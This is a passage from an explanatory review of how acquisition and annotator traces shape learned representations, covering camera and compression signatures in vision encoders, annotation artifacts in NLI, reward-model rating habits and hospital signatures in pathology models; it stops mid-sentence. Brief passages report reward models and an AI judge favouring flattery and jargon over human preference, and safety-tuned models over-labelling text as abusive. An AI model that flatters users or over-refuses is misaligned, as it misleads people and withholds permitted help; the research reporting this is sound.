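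Ramos and colleagues compressed photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted by what they show, using a randomly chosen setting for each one. They then trained a linear probe to recover the setting from the image's embedding. Because the settings were random, the probe could not infer them from the subject of the photograph. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the probe identified the correct setting out of six more than 80% of the time, against 17% for guessing, although people can hardly see the differences. Results were similar for sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised encoders generally encoded these processing traces least, while supervised encoders varied with their design.

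The camera's effect is harder to study because no one can retake an existing photograph with a different camera. Ramos and colleagues assembled FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs with metadata recording each camera's model and settings. They included at most ten photographs per user per month and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate.

Even so, a photograph's subject could reveal the camera settings. Night photographs, for example, often need a high ISO value (a more sensitive sensor), according to a plain-language account of *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. A probe that seemed to detect the ISO setting might therefore only be detecting darkness. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 90% of every photograph, which left the encoders able to recognise almost nothing in it. Using only the remaining border, a probe on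 most CLIP-type encoders could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed below 10% for identifying the exact camera among 88 models.

The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* reports that probes did better when the photographs were left uncovered, so what people photograph on Flickr seems to be connected with the camera and settings they use. The supplement also tests the encoders on images that other researchers had recaptured with a much wider range of camera settings. A probe could identify the settings well above chance from all three types of encoder, so the self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to the camera but still carry some information about it.

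These results show that the traces are encoded. To test whether they affect what a model does, Ramos and colleagues built a second dataset, PairCams, by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle and under the same conditions, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave the encoder one photograph from a pair and checked whether the other had the closest embedding in a collection of images. In the easy version, every image in the collection came from a different type of camera than the first photograph. In the hard version, every image except the correct match came from the same type of camera as the first photograph.

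Every encoder did worse in the hard version. The drop was largest for CLIP-type encoders, one of which went from finding nearly every partner to finding fewer than 85%. Self-supervised encoders were among the least affected. Both versions required the same match, so the drop must come from the type of camera. PairCams cannot show which part of the camera is responsible, because the lens, sensor and built-in software all changed together.

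Compression had a similar effect on object recognition. Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common category among its nearest neighbours in the training set. With a CLIP-type encoder, four of one image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right category when every image had the same compression. That number rose to eight when only images in the right category shared its compression setting, and fell to two when only images in the wrong categories did.

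Those two arrangements are extreme. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than with uniform compression. A trace can determine the model's prediction when it correlates with the categories, but it adds only a little noise when it is unrelated to them.

### How training data creates the sensitivity

Ramos and colleagues could not explain why some encoders were so sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues measured three things to test whether the traces act as shortcuts because they correlate with the labels or captions in the training data.

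- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear probe that recovers the processing or camera settings from the embeddings. It tests whether a trace is encoded.
- **Semantic prediction** is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that identifies what an image shows. It tests whether the embeddings are still good for their main purpose.
- **Semantic prediction distraction** is the amount by which a trace changes the result of such a task. It tests whether the trace is used.

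They calculated distraction from the comparisons just described:

distraction by processing = | accuracy when the right category shares the image's setting − accuracy when the wrong categories share it |

distraction by camera = | success when the wrong photographs share the query's camera type − success when they do not |

A score of zero means that the trace made no difference to overall accuracy.

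The first comparison used two versions of ImageNet. Compression settings were slightly more strongly associated with the categories in the larger version, where Cramér's V was 0.067, than in the smaller, where it was 0.047 (0 means no association and 1 means a complete one). Networks trained on the larger version encoded more traces and were more easily affected by them. But the two versions also differ in size and number of categories, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

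The next experiment varied how strongly compression correlated with category. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 compression labels by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and assigned one label at random to each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then gave each training image its category's label with probability p, or a random label otherwise, and recompressed the image to match. At p = 0, compression is unrelated to category. At p = 100%, knowing an image's compression label narrows the possible categories from 1,000 to about 45, the average number that share a label.

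They trained a new network for each of several values of p and tested them all on the same original photographs. At p = 0, a probe could barely recover the compression setting, and did worse than with a network trained on unaltered ImageNet. This suggests that the weak correlations in ordinary ImageNet are enough to teach a network something about compression. Metadata prediction and distraction both increased with p. Accuracy on the original photographs held steady while the correlation was weak, then fell as it became strong. On test images recompressed by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose instead, because those images preserved the correlation and the shortcut still worked, as in the engineered hospital cohorts.

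Networks trained with the compression rule also became better at encoding the amount of resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture (the size of the lens opening), although nobody had manipulated these traces. The networks seem to have become sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general. Two other network designs gave similar results, as did a version of the experiment that tied resizing, instead of compression, to the categories.

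Measurements inside the networks fit this account. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, probes predicted the compression setting more accurately at each of the first three of its five stages, then less accurately, as if the later stages were discarding that information. In a network trained with a strong correlation, probe accuracy kept rising through the last stage. The same happened with resizing.

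Recompression creates an artificial link, so Stojnić and colleagues also looked for natural links between camera settings and image content in LAION, a collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of the images still had metadata recorded by the camera. They grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that topic and camera settings were correlated. Photographers used longer lenses for football than for plots of land, and different exposure times for birds than for kitchens.

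They drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from these images. They treated each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO value as one camera label.

| Training set | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | For each camera label, only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | For each camera label, equal numbers from every topic | 0.166 |

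They trained CLIP-type networks on each set. The stronger link consistently produced more distraction by the camera type and poorer object recognition. The weaker link tended to reduce distraction, and it gave the best recognition. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern, although probes should have recovered the camera settings more easily after training on the stronger set if the correlation had taught the networks to encode them. Stojnić and colleagues regard distraction as the more important measure, which is reasonable if the question is whether a trace affects the output. But the unclear metadata result makes this part of their case weaker than the compression experiment. Choosing different images also changes which subjects appear with which settings, whereas recompression does not change the subject of any photograph.

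The explanation accounts for the differences between encoder types. Labels and captions describe what an image shows, so a trace that correlates with the subject helps a supervised or CLIP-type network predict them. Self-supervised networks are not trained to predict labels or captions. A trace may still help them because two copies of one photograph share the same camera, which would explain why these networks remain somewhat sensitive to traces.

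### Reducing the sensitivity

Self-supervised networks are also usually trained on images that have been heavily and randomly altered. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was the main reason for these networks' lower sensitivity. They trained a CLIP-type network with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The alterations made a probe much worse at recovering the processing settings, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera settings. Alterations cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, encodes relatively little about the apparatus even though it was trained without heavy alterations.

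The alterations work because they make the trace unreliable while the label stays the same. Blurring removes much of the fine pixel pattern left by compression and sharpening. Random colour changes and conversion to greyscale obscure how a particular camera renders colour. A network that relied on these patterns would often be wrong during training, so training favours shapes and other features that survive the alterations. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera, while all three alterations together reduced both.

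Retraining a large model is expensive, so they also developed a method for finished models. It leaves the encoder alone and adds one linear layer, f, which converts each embedding x into a new one, f(x). A second component, h, tries to predict the compression setting from f(x). The two train in turns. First h learns to recover the setting while f stays fixed. Then h stays fixed while f changes to make recovery harder, by minimising a sum of three penalties:

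penalty = 40 × (how far f(x) has moved from x) + 20 × (how similar f makes two images with the same compression setting) + 1 × (how far h's prediction is from giving every setting equal probability)

The first term preserves the useful content of the embedding, and the other two remove the trace. After ten rounds, the researchers discard h and keep f. The method needs labels only for compression settings, which they created by recompressing ImageNet photographs.

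The next table shows results for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The compression and manufacturer columns give the accuracy of a probe. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time for compression and 11.1% for manufacturer.

| Method | Compression | Manufacturer | Object recognition | Distraction by compression | Distraction by camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
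| Altered training images | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

With both methods, compression barely affected recognition, although a probe could still recover the setting more often than chance. A trace can thus remain encoded even when a nearest-neighbour classifier barely depends on it. Reducing this dependence lowered recognition accuracy by 1.7 points, but for the large public encoders, the added layer left recognition about the same or improved it slightly.

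The layer learned only from compression settings, yet it also reduced sensitivity to the manufacturer and type of camera. Saleknia and Sabokrou instead expect that suppressing one trace will lead the network to use another, at least in classifiers that identify which collection an image came from. The two views are compatible because any trace that distinguishes the collections helps such a classifier, whereas a trace helps an object-recognition network only to the extent that it correlates with the objects.

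If traces are shortcuts, removing them should help most with unfamiliar images. Stojnić and colleagues tested the public encoders on damaged photographs, artistic renderings and sketches. The added layer helped in many cases, with the largest gains for the most sensitive encoders, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse. Altering the training images raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Part of that gain may be unrelated to cameras, since a network trained on greyscale images is better prepared for colourless drawings.

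### Why sensitive encoders detect generated images

A camera's lens, sensor and software each affect the fine pattern of pixels in a photograph. An image generator produces pictures by a different process, so an encoder that registers such patterns can help distinguish them from photographs. Earlier researchers had noticed that CLIP embeddings worked well for this without special training.

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to traces was the reason. They took the networks from the compression experiment and classified each test picture as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet was right for 57.3% of pictures on average, which is modest for a two-way choice. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and category did better, although their training had nothing to do with generated pictures.

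Generated images may also carry traces of cameras. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks entirely on images from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. Stable Diffusion had apparently reproduced the link between subjects and pixel patterns in its training data. Zeng and colleagues found similar traces of whole datasets. They trained a separate generator on each of YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network could tell which generator had made an image 77.6% of the time, nearly as often as it could tell which dataset a real image came from.

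## Annotator signatures in labels, text and ratings

Annotators, the people who prepare training data, may write a model's input text, choose the label it is trained to predict, or do both. They can therefore leave traces in the labels as well as the input, whereas a camera leaves its trace only in the picture.

People are also less steady than machines. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, and whether later training preserves the distortion. Hundreds of annotators can also leave the same signature because they follow the same guidelines.

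### Clues in the wording

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

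Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it reached 53.9% on familiar types of text and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

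The workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. They wrote entailments by replacing "dog" with "animal" or dropping a number, and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a reason. Their contradictions used words such as "nobody" or said the people in the photograph were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Some of these habits probably came from the guidelines, whose sample premise was about two dogs running through a field. The sample answers mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets on a couch.

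Language models leave similar clues to the label in the examples they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) gave three models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers given only the hypotheses correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the models' examples, compared with 72% of the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones, so GPT-4 and the workers must have left some of the same clues. The shared instructions may be the reason, though GPT-4 may also have learned from SNLI itself.

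### Partial-input baselines

Gururangan and colleagues' test is a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) lists the steps: choose one part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a model from scratch, and test it. If that part should not be enough to determine the label, a high score means it contains an unintended clue. The method works without a record of who wrote each example, so it is useful for old datasets.

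A dataset can contain annotation artifacts even when a model given only part of each input scores poorly. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Together the two letters gave the label (A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction), but each letter was equally common under every label. A model given only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore did no better than chance, while a model given both could infer the label from the letters. They found a milder case in SNLI itself, where adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously missed.

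A high score doesn't prove that a model trained on the full input relies on the clue. Gururangan and colleagues tested three such models separately on the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and on those it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, which they took as a sign that the models rely heavily on the clue. But hypotheses without telltale words may be harder for other reasons.

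Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether a model relies on clues in the hypothesis. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a caption about a green field but follows from one about the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would mostly keep the old label and be wrong. Across 300 edited SNLI examples, the full model was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. The model had learned to use the premise despite the clues, though not reliably in every case.

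Stronger models make the baseline harder to interpret. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models on multiple-choice questions, showing them only the answer options. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning sometimes included a guess at the missing question. That guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the final answer was correct and 9% of the time when the answer was wrong. Written reasoning may not describe how a model reached its answer, but the match suggests that some of the success came from knowledge of science rather than careless question writing.

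### Annotator-disjoint splits

The clues in SNLI were common to many workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for the habits of individuals in three collections whose annotators had written the questions or hypotheses. They first trained the language model BERT with and without a code identifying each example's author. They then tested it on authors who were absent from the training data:

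| Collection | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without author code | Accuracy with author code | Change in accuracy on groups of new authors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

A question's correct answer does not depend on who wrote the question, so any gain from the code is a sign of annotator habits. The gain for CommonsenseQA could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). A model could often do without the code, because it could recognise the most productive annotators from their text. Its F1 score, which balances missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five annotators in CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for those in MultiNLI.

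The last column comes from an annotator-disjoint split, in which no annotator contributes to both the training and test sets. A random split puts each annotator's examples on both sides, so a model can benefit from annotators' personal habits undetected. Using a disjoint split is like testing an X-ray model at a new hospital. Geva and colleagues compared disjoint splits for five groups of five less productive annotators with random splits of the same size. Accuracy was lower on the disjoint split for all five groups in OpenBookQA and for about half the groups in the other two datasets.

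An unfamiliar author may write harder examples. To check this, the researchers held out one productive author at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that author's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If difficulty were the only cause, this should have helped little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed in MultiNLI, where the gaps therefore seem to reflect difficulty. Some of the rise could come from learning the author's favourite subjects as well as the author's style.

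When several people label the same texts, a disjoint split needs more care. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) distinguishes an instance split, which tests on new texts labelled by familiar annotators, from an annotator split, which tests on new annotators but may repeat the texts. Testing both kinds of generalisation at once requires that the training and test sets share neither texts nor annotators. Even recent benchmarks often skip the annotator split. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a shared task on learning from disagreement, reports that every test annotator had also appeared in training.

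### Thresholds in labels

Annotators can leave a signature in the labels without touching the text or image. Imagine two radiologists who agree exactly on how strong the signs of pneumonia are in each film, on a scale s from 0 to 1. One writes "pneumonia" whenever s is above 0.3, and the other only when it is above 0.6. With t for each reader's threshold,

Y = 1 if s(W) > t(A), and 0 otherwise

A film with s = 0.45 is positive for the first radiologist and negative for the second. A model trained on the first radiologist's labels learns to call it positive, so it reproduces that radiologist's threshold. If the two label equally many such films, a model that cannot tell who read a film does best by giving it a probability of one half, although neither radiologist is in doubt. If they work at different hospitals, anything that identifies the hospital also reveals the threshold, and the model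 can fit the labels better by using it. The looser labelling standard at one of Zech and colleagues' hospitals may have had this effect.

Language models that label text also differ in how readily they apply a label. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML marked too few texts as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 marked too many. The researchers attributed the excess to safety training that encourages caution.

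Relabelling the same items makes it possible to separate the item from the rater. Each label can then be written as

label = item effect + rater effect + remainder

When every rater labels every item, a difference between two raters' averages cannot come from the items, because both averages cover the same items. The intraclass correlation builds on this separation of rater differences from item differences.

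*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 sentence pairs that the same four people had labelled and explained. Agreement between any two annotators was moderate, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). One annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. A classifier could identify the annotator from a single label and explanation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it used the average of 50 annotations by one person, accuracy rose to 96.4%, though the test groups must have overlapped heavily, since there were only 250 test items.

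As a check, Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. This left the content of every item unchanged and broke only the link between annotations by the same person. The differences in writing style between annotators were much larger in the real data than in the shuffled data, so they came from the annotators themselves.

### Reward models

Companies that build chatbots often train them with a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score responses. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

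P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r is a response's score and σ converts any number into a probability. The formula has no term for the rater, so the scores absorb whatever habits the raters share. Training the chatbot to earn higher scores can then pass those habits on.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched for such habits in seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of responses, they took the difference between the two embeddings and used a sparse autoencoder to express it as 32 features, of which about four were active per pair. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. Refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 points on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, whereas complying with a violent or illegal request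 lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked informality, which raters in two other datasets disliked.

These datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, so the comparison has the same weakness as one between two hospitals. Better evidence of personal differences comes from a single dataset, where giving each annotator separate weights for some features improved predictions of that annotator's other choices.

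A reward model may also exaggerate a pattern in its training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to produce pairs of responses that differed mainly in one property: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The average correlation between having more of a property and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

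The training labels favored the same features as the models, but sometimes only slightly. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they had picked it 65.5% of the time. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated response counted as worse reduced the conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%. New raters judged the edited pairs, so some of the original conflict may come from differences between the two groups of raters rather than from a fault that the model added.

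Annotator-disjoint splits could help settle this, but many public preference datasets do not identify their annotators. HelpSteer2 is one of them, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) had to use a rating's position in the list as a proxy for the annotator. MultiPref does identify its 227 annotators and has four ratings for each of 10,461 response pairs. But *ResponseRank* (2025) chose its MultiPref test pairs at random, so the same annotators almost certainly appear in both the training and test data.

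### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly let language models supply the ratings. Giving these models written rules does not necessarily remove their rating habits. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma chose between responses using a constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages flattering the user. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave flattery a positive weight.

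*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) compares what happens when a language model writes training text with what happens when it only supplies ratings. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is calculated for two judges and their students. For each student, the researchers average the win rates the two judges give it, then calculate how far its own judge's rate exceeds that average, as a percentage of the average. If a student's own judge gives it a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The final score averages this excess over both students.

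The score reached 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini with one type of student, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA. A separate classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, although the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' work. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, which shows that the judges were responding partly to style.

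When students learned instead from the models' choices between pairs of existing responses, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students of the same type learned from the models' text. A rater's signature seems to pass more easily through writing than through ratings. However, the training methods also differed, and a choice between two responses conveys far less information than a full answer.

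### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to treating differences between annotators as a defect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that people weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently when they compare responses, and that these differences reflect human values rather than labelling errors. If the aim is to learn what different people want, the rater is part of the world being measured. The 3,603 annotators for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), who came from five countries, were accordingly told to rely only on their own opinions. Removing the rater effect from such data would remove the differences of opinion it was collected to record.

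Disagreement can also be a sign that the item is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues describe two annotators who both notice that a premise and hypothesis share words. One accepts this as enough for entailment, while the other chooses "neutral" because a detail lacks support. A majority vote hides such disagreement, since 4–0 and 3–1 votes give the same label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the proportions instead, and trains reward models to predict how uncertain a preference is as well as its direction.

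Repeated ratings can help show whether a pattern follows the item or the rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how inconsistent annotators were in two datasets. In one, PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict inconsistency well in either dataset. But a check for inconsistency would miss a steady bias, such as that of the lenient radiologist in the example above, who applies a low threshold every time.

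## Measuring how strongly a representation encodes its source

Probes can often recover the hospital, the camera or the annotator from a model's embeddings. To compare models, researchers also need to know how strongly the source shapes each model's embeddings. They measure this by the accuracy of a source probe or by counting how often records with similar embeddings share a source. Microscope slides of tissue suit both methods because public archives record the disease and the hospital for each slide, and researchers can run the same slides through twenty or more pathology foundation models.

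### How a slide acquires a hospital signature

To make a slide, a laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and sets it in paraffin, then cuts a thin section and stains it. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces the digital image. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) explains how these steps leave traces. Freezing and fixing alter tissue in different ways, the colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long the tissue spends in it, and scanners differ in calibration and magnification.

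One study of The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals, trained a network for each of six cancers to identify the site that had submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network that received the patients' clinical details instead, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, averaged only 0.623. Most of what identifies a site therefore seems to come from the way the laboratories made the slides, although tissue may also show differences between patients that clinical records miss. Standardising the colours left the average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer and every method tested.

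Howard and colleagues also built an artificial signature, using slides from a single site so that real differences between laboratories would have little effect. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69 patients. The researchers varied how many targets lacked the oestrogen receptor, a real biological difference, and how many had an artificially altered stain. When all 23 had the altered stain, the AUC was 1.00, and colour correction brought it no lower than 0.934. As more targets had the altered stain, increasing the biological difference no longer steadily improved the network's accuracy. The balance between the two depends partly on how strongly the researchers altered the stain.

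### Testing predictions with the hospitals kept apart

Howard and colleagues next tested whether the signature inflates the accuracy of medical predictions. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and uses each in turn as the test set, training on the rest. Normally each part contains slides from every hospital. They compared this with a version that keeps each hospital's slides in a single part, much like an annotator-disjoint split. An optimisation program chose the division that best balanced the outcomes between the parts.

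With the hospitals mixed, networks could predict 56 characteristics of the patients or their tumours. With the hospitals kept apart, accuracy fell for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. Predictions of tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and of HER2 (a protein that guides treatment) in breast cancer, did not lose accuracy. Networks could easily identify the hospital in those cancers too, so a hospital's signature can be readable from the slides without making a prediction more accurate.

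The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks that had trained on other Chicago slides misclassified Chicago patients of European ancestry as African more often than networks that had not. The comparison involved only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry, but we would expect this error if the networks had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry.

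Howard and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the hospitals apart can also lower accuracy by hiding a real link between tissue and outcome, if that link exists at only one site.

### Source probes

These experiments trained new networks on the images. A source probe is instead a linear probe that names the hospital from a finished model's embeddings. For each hospital c, it takes the embedding z and computes

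score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c)

and predicts the hospital with the highest score. Training changes only the weights w and the constants b.

A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into small patches. If patches from one slide appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the slide instead of the hospital. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) therefore put patients with several slides only in the training set.

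DenseNet and KimiaNet have the same design, but DenseNet was trained on ordinary photographs and KimiaNet was trained to classify cancers from TCGA slides. A small neural network trained on their embeddings of TCGA slides from 24 sites identified the correct site for 70% of slides with DenseNet and 86% with KimiaNet. KimiaNet's embeddings also gave higher accuracy within every cancer type, so their advantage did not come only from differences in which cancers each hospital treats.

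Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet used the hospital patterns to classify cancers, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Training on tissue probably makes a network better at representing stain and texture in general, which would help a probe predict the hospital even if the cancer classifier didn't use those features.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, applied a linear probe to ten pathology foundation models. They used TCGA slides covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each of the 20 available combinations, they took ten patches of regular tissue from each of ten slides, making 2,000 patches. Depending on the model, the probe classified the centre correctly for 93.2% to 99.3% of patches, whereas always guessing one of the two largest centres would have been right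 for 25%. Accuracy for cancer type was lower, at 68.9% to 83.0%. Some patches may contain too little information to identify the cancer, while the stain is visible in nearly all of them.

Probe accuracies this high are hardly useful for comparing models. They also don't measure how much of the embedding the signature occupies. Suppose the hospital shifts one number in the embedding by 0.01, the cancer type shifts another by 1, and nothing else varies. A probe can multiply the small shift by 100 and identify the hospital perfectly, yet the distance between two patches depends almost entirely on their cancer types.

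### Counting neighbours

De Jong and colleagues therefore introduced the robustness index, which depends on distances. For each patch i, they find the k patches with the most similar embeddings and count how many share its cancer type y and how many share its centre c. The index is the ratio of the two totals over all n patches:

R(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here j runs over the k nearest neighbours of patch i, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set k to 50. If on average 30 of the 50 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. A value above 1 means neighbours match on cancer type more often than on centre.

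| Model | Probe accuracy, cancer type | Probe accuracy, centre | Robustness index (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 72.7% | 93.2% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 1.2 |

The probe accuracies for the two Virchow models come from the shorter of their two available embeddings. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1. UNI and Virchow2 have almost the same probe accuracy for the centre, but in UNI the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which patches lie close together, and in Virchow2 it has slightly less.

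In practice, even an embedding with no trace of the centre would have a finite index, because some neighbours would share the centre by chance, although De Jong and colleagues suggest the index would approach infinity. With the combinations of cancer type and centre in their dataset, an embedding that grouped patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would draw an average of a quarter of each patch's neighbours from its own centre, for an index of about 4. Neighbours chosen at random would match on cancer type and on centre 21% of the time each, for an index of 1.

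The index describes how a model arranges patches. To connect that arrangement with errors, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict each patch's cancer type. When the prediction was wrong, they measured what share of the neighbours that had voted for the wrong type came from the same centre as the patch. They call the neighbours in this share same-centre confounders. The analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so a model insensitive to the centre should have produced a share of about 20%. The share was higher in every model, and it was above 95% for the closest wrong-type neighbours in Phikon-v2.

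For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the analysis is evidence that the representation encodes the medical centre and also that the classifier uses this information and makes errors because of it, since the neighbours alone determine its answer. A linear classifier might give the centre little weight. De Jong and colleagues found that a linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour method often got wrong because of the centre. This is weaker evidence that the centre causes the linear classifier's errors, since a patch with little informative tissue would be difficult for both.

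### PathoROB and a different robustness index

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, and found robustness deficits in all 20 models tested. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and the hospital a patch came from could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

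PathoROB also has a "robustness index", but on a different scale. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but from a different hospital, and OS is the number with a different class but from the same hospital, both totalled over all patches. The index excludes neighbours that match on both or on neither, because their closeness can't be attributed to one factor rather than the other. The index runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two kinds of neighbour are equally common.

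The example with 30 and 40 matches shows why no one can convert one index into the other. The 50 neighbours could divide in several ways:

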